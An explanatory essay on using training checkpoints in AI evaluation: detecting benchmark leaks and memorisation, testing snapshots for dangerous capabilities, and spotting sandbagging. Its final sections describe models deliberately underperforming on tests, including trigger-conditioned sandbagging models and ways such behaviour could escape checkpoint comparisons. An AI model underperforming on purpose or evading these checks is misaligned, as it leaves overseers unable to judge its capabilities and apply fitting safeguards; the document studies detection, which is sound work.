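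In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied this calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, to Pythia checkpoints. They knew when each batch of text had entered training, so they could compare its change in predictability with the change for text the models had never trained on. They found that larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and that they could predict the pattern in larger models from the results of smaller ones.

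The calculation assumes that the loss on the suspect text and the control text would have fallen equally if the suspect text had not been in the training data. If the suspect text is a mathematics exam and the control is news, a training stage with a lot of other mathematics could lower the loss more on the exam than on the news, even without a leak. The calculation also assumes that the model did not train on the suspect text before the first checkpoint, because it would miss any fall in loss that happened earlier. Even when both assumptions hold, the method estimates an average over many texts and can't show that the model memorised any particular one.

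A developer who controls training can make a better comparison by continuing from one checkpoint twice, once with the suspect text and once without. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did this with Pythia in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. After one exposure to a 256-token passage in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of it.

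They also examined passages that the same model seemed to have memorised even though they were rare in its training data. Most followed a template or an obvious pattern, such as a numbered list, or were variants of more common text. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the passage first appeared could already reproduce it exactly. An evaluator without that checkpoint would have mistaken prediction for memorisation. In support of this, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used a model of about a billion weights, removed every exact copy of 1,000 apparently memorised passages from the training data. The new model could still complete a significant share of them word for word.

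Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, used paired runs to study leaked questions. They continued training a small Pythia model with four copies each of 200 questions, then compared its losses on those questions with its losses on 200 others. They did this with five random seeds and paired each run with one that contained none of the questions. The table shows how much the leak widened the gap in loss between the two groups of questions, relative to the normal spread of losses.

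| What the training data contained | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 |
| The same words in a shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

Before this correction, leaking only the answers appeared to have an effect of 0.19. The clean runs had the same gap, so the two groups of questions must have differed from the start or diverged during ordinary training.

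A negative result means little unless the test could have detected a leak. If seen and unseen questions differ by *e* standard deviations on average, the smallest leaked share of *m* questions that a test would detect 80% of the time is approximately

α = 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

For the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and a difference of half a standard deviation, a leak of less than about 14%, or 177 questions, would often go unnoticed. This estimate may be too optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the number of questions in nine suitable cases, the tests detected between 1% and 74% of leaks instead of the intended 80%. The formula mostly gave small sample sizes, for which its approximation works poorly.

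Text that a model has seen only once is especially hard to identify as training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, took a Pythia checkpoint from step 97,000 and compared text the model had trained on by that step with text scheduled for later. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, six published detection methods, including a simple loss comparison, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

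Many earlier studies reported better results, but some compared old articles with recent ones. On one such collection, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

Wang and colleagues used a single checkpoint to judge each text. Adding an earlier checkpoint and averaging over a whole test should make a weak trace of a leak easier to find. The evaluator should choose checkpoints close to the suspected leak, because *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reinforcement learning can hide the evidence.

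### Testing snapshots during training

A developer can also test a model at intervals during training to catch a dangerous capability soon after it appears. Anthropic (2026) tested multiple saved versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which it calls snapshots, to track how capabilities related to catastrophic risks changed during training. Some snapshots had received broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only", meaning that they had no safeguards and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

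Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) also mentions snapshots from "various points during the training process", but the reported results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated. External testers receive different versions of the model, with or without training to refuse harmful requests. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has committed to regular tests against thresholds for catastrophic risk. The card's introduction to the evaluations does not specify the interval between snapshots or how much effort testers should put into eliciting each one's abilities.

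Without these details, an outsider cannot tell how soon the tests would detect a new capability. For example, Qin and colleagues' model gained 17 points in the third stage, nearly 13 of them in the first two-thirds. A developer who tested only at the end of each stage would not have seen that increase until the stage was over.

The descriptions of the Opus 4.6 snapshots also suggest that they were taken after pretraining, when the model could already follow instructions. Qin and colleagues' model could fix more than a quarter of the bugs before it reached that stage. Waiting until a model is easy to test could therefore delay the discovery of a capability by much of the training run.

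A developer can allow for both problems by setting the alarm below the level that would be dangerous. Suppose that a score of 40% on a hacking test would require stronger security, that scores can rise by 12 points between tests, and that limited elicitation may hide another 8 points. The alarm should go off at 40 − 12 − 8 = 20%. Testing more often would reduce the 12-point allowance, and better elicitation would reduce the 8-point one. Both allowances are estimates, though, and scores can rise by more than they allow when a skill appears abruptly. For a few skills, Howe's work on precursors offers an earlier warning.

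Refusals are one important way a model's abilities can stay hidden, and testing a helpful-only version addresses this. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running online influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run an operation by itself. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the fully trained model lacked the ability or only declined to use it.

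### When a later model scores below its predecessor

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model that hides a dangerous capability in this way might be released with too few safeguards. If a model scores lower than an earlier checkpoint, sandbagging is one possible explanation.

Nobody appears to have tested how well this comparison detects sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists five proposed detection methods, such as adding noise to the weights or training probes on activations, and none of them uses an earlier checkpoint.

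*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested sandbagging detection but deliberately ruled out comparing a model with the original it was made from. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. A second team had to find those two. The rules barred it from working out which public models the five came from, because it could then have compared their scores with the originals'. Without that information, the second team judged only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was also allowed to train the models.

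Comparing the models with their originals would probably have helped. One of the sandbagging models was a 70-billion-weight model trained to imitate one with 8 billion, so it scored well below its original on many tests. But teaching two of the honest models harmless odd habits, such as switching languages, also lowered their scores on a hacking test by about ten points. That was the smallest drop that counted as sandbagging in the game, so the organisers left those results out. They wrote that they could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability.

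A model's size does not predict what it should score either. At noughts and crosses, the 8-billion-parameter reference model scored 97%, higher than much larger honest models. The detecting team also gave a 95% probability of sandbagging to a copy of the reference model padded with layers that did nothing.

Ordinary training can lower a later model's score in several ways. The model may have learned to refuse, as in the Opus 5 example. It may have forgotten some facts, or even a skill. In Howe's tests, a small Pythia model partly forgot how to copy. The model may also have become worse at following the test's instructions. Harmon and colleagues found that one model trained for mathematics lost points in many subjects mainly because it ignored parts of the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models specialised in programming sometimes answered simple factual questions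 and then added code, which made the answer hard to extract.

A model's score also depends on how often it declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, although the difference was within the margin of error. An evaluator who saw only the net score might suspect that the newer model was hiding knowledge, even though it answered more questions correctly.

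The evaluator should therefore first check whether the drop is larger than chance would produce. Comparing the models question by question makes this easier. Suppose that on 500 questions, the earlier model alone solved 30 and the later model alone solved 15, so the score fell by three points. McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that their models were sandbagging, considers only these 45 questions:

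z = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.2

This would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. If the evaluator had compared only the overall scores, which were around 30%, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.9 points, so a three-point drop would have looked like noise.

If the drop is real, testing a helpful-only version of the model shows how much of it comes from refusals. Brief training can then help distinguish hidden ability from forgetting. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct example of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. One example could hardly restore dozens of unrelated forgotten facts. But the training also raised some honest models' scores, perhaps by teaching them the format, so a recovery does not prove that the model was underperforming on purpose. The higher score matters for decisions about safeguards whether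 or not the underperformance was deliberate.

Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging by reading what its models write during tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the system card, reports that the company had another model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version. The commentary objects that this method relies on a model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. Comparing the versions' scores would not rely on that, and Anthropic evidently had the versions needed for the comparison.

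Even a perfect comparison would miss some sandbagging. The score would not fall if the earlier checkpoint was already underperforming, or if a more capable model held its score at its predecessor's level. Taylor and colleagues' models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat detection methods based on their answers, and imitating a model's own predecessor would look even less suspicious. To the developer, the training stage would look like one that had failed to improve the model.
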